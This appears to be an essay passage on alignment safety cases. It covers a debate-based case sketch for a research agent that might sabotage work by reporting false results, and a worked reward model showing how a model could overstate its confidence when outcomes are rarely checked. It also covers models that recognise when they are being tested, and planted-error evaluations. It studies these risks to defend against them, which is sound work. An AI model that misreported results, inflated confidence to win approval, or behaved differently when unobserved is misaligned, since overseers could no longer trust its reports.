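*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows what an AI company would still have to establish, using the example of an AI agent that does research for the company and might sabotage the research by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate and then has to argue four things: that the agent has become good at debating, that being good at debating makes it mostly honest, that it won't become much less honest once in use, and that the company can tolerate the mistakes that remain. The prover-estimator method mainly helps with the second claim. The sketch concludes that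 the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, add two more problems. A person still has to judge the small claims that a debate ends with, and some of these will depend on questions like "How relevant is this experiment to the new model?" Existing debate methods also combine such claims as steps in a deduction, while a safety case has to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that may share assumptions.

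### When a good record doesn't carry over

A company might try to avoid these problems by checking the AI system's calibration on old safety cases. It would ask the system to assess many cases with known outcomes and compare its stated confidence with the results. Good calibration on these cases justifies trusting the system on new ones only if the new cases resemble the old ones, as with a conformal threshold. The new cases may differ in whether anyone will find out that the system was wrong, which could greatly affect its answers.

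Suppose training rewards a model with $b$ whenever it gets a safety case approved, which requires a stated confidence of at least $t$. If people eventually learn whether the argument was right, the model also pays a Brier penalty. Let $c$ be the chance that they do, $q$ the true probability that the argument is right, and $p$ the model's stated confidence. Leaving out a term that doesn't depend on $p$, its expected reward is:

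$$b\cdot\mathbf{1}[p \ge t] - c\,(p-q)^2$$

Suppose an argument has a 70% chance of being right, the approval threshold is 95%, and the reward for approval is small, $b = 0.01$. Overstating the confidence as 95% adds an expected penalty of $0.25^2 c = 0.0625c$, where $c$ is the chance that people learn the outcome. If they always learn it, the penalty exceeds the reward, so the model does best by reporting 70%. If they learn only one outcome in a hundred, the penalty is about 0.0006, and the model does best by reporting 95%.

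A model that responded to both incentives would be perfectly calibrated on the cases that people could score and overconfident on most of the others. Testing it on more cases that people could score wouldn't reveal the overconfidence. Training could produce this pattern without the model planning it, if cases with known outcomes look different from the rest.

Researchers already take seriously the possibility that models can tell when someone is testing them. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because hiding it from capable models is becoming infeasible. With larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made a model more likely to recognize a test. OpenAI's guidelines suggest that developers also track this tendency and set limits that would block a training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI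 models safer*.

A proof checker, or a simple control like the gate on the water tank, works the same way whether or not the AI system is honest. A company can therefore avoid this problem wherever either can replace the model's judgment.

For the rest of the argument, Bowkis and colleagues suggest creating cases where someone knows the answer. One team could plant errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Researchers could also give non-experts an AI assistant and a task that only experts can judge, then have experts grade the results. Both tests would measure how often reviewers accept bad arguments. But planted errors may be easier to find than errors that survive training for human approval, so the measured rate could be too low.
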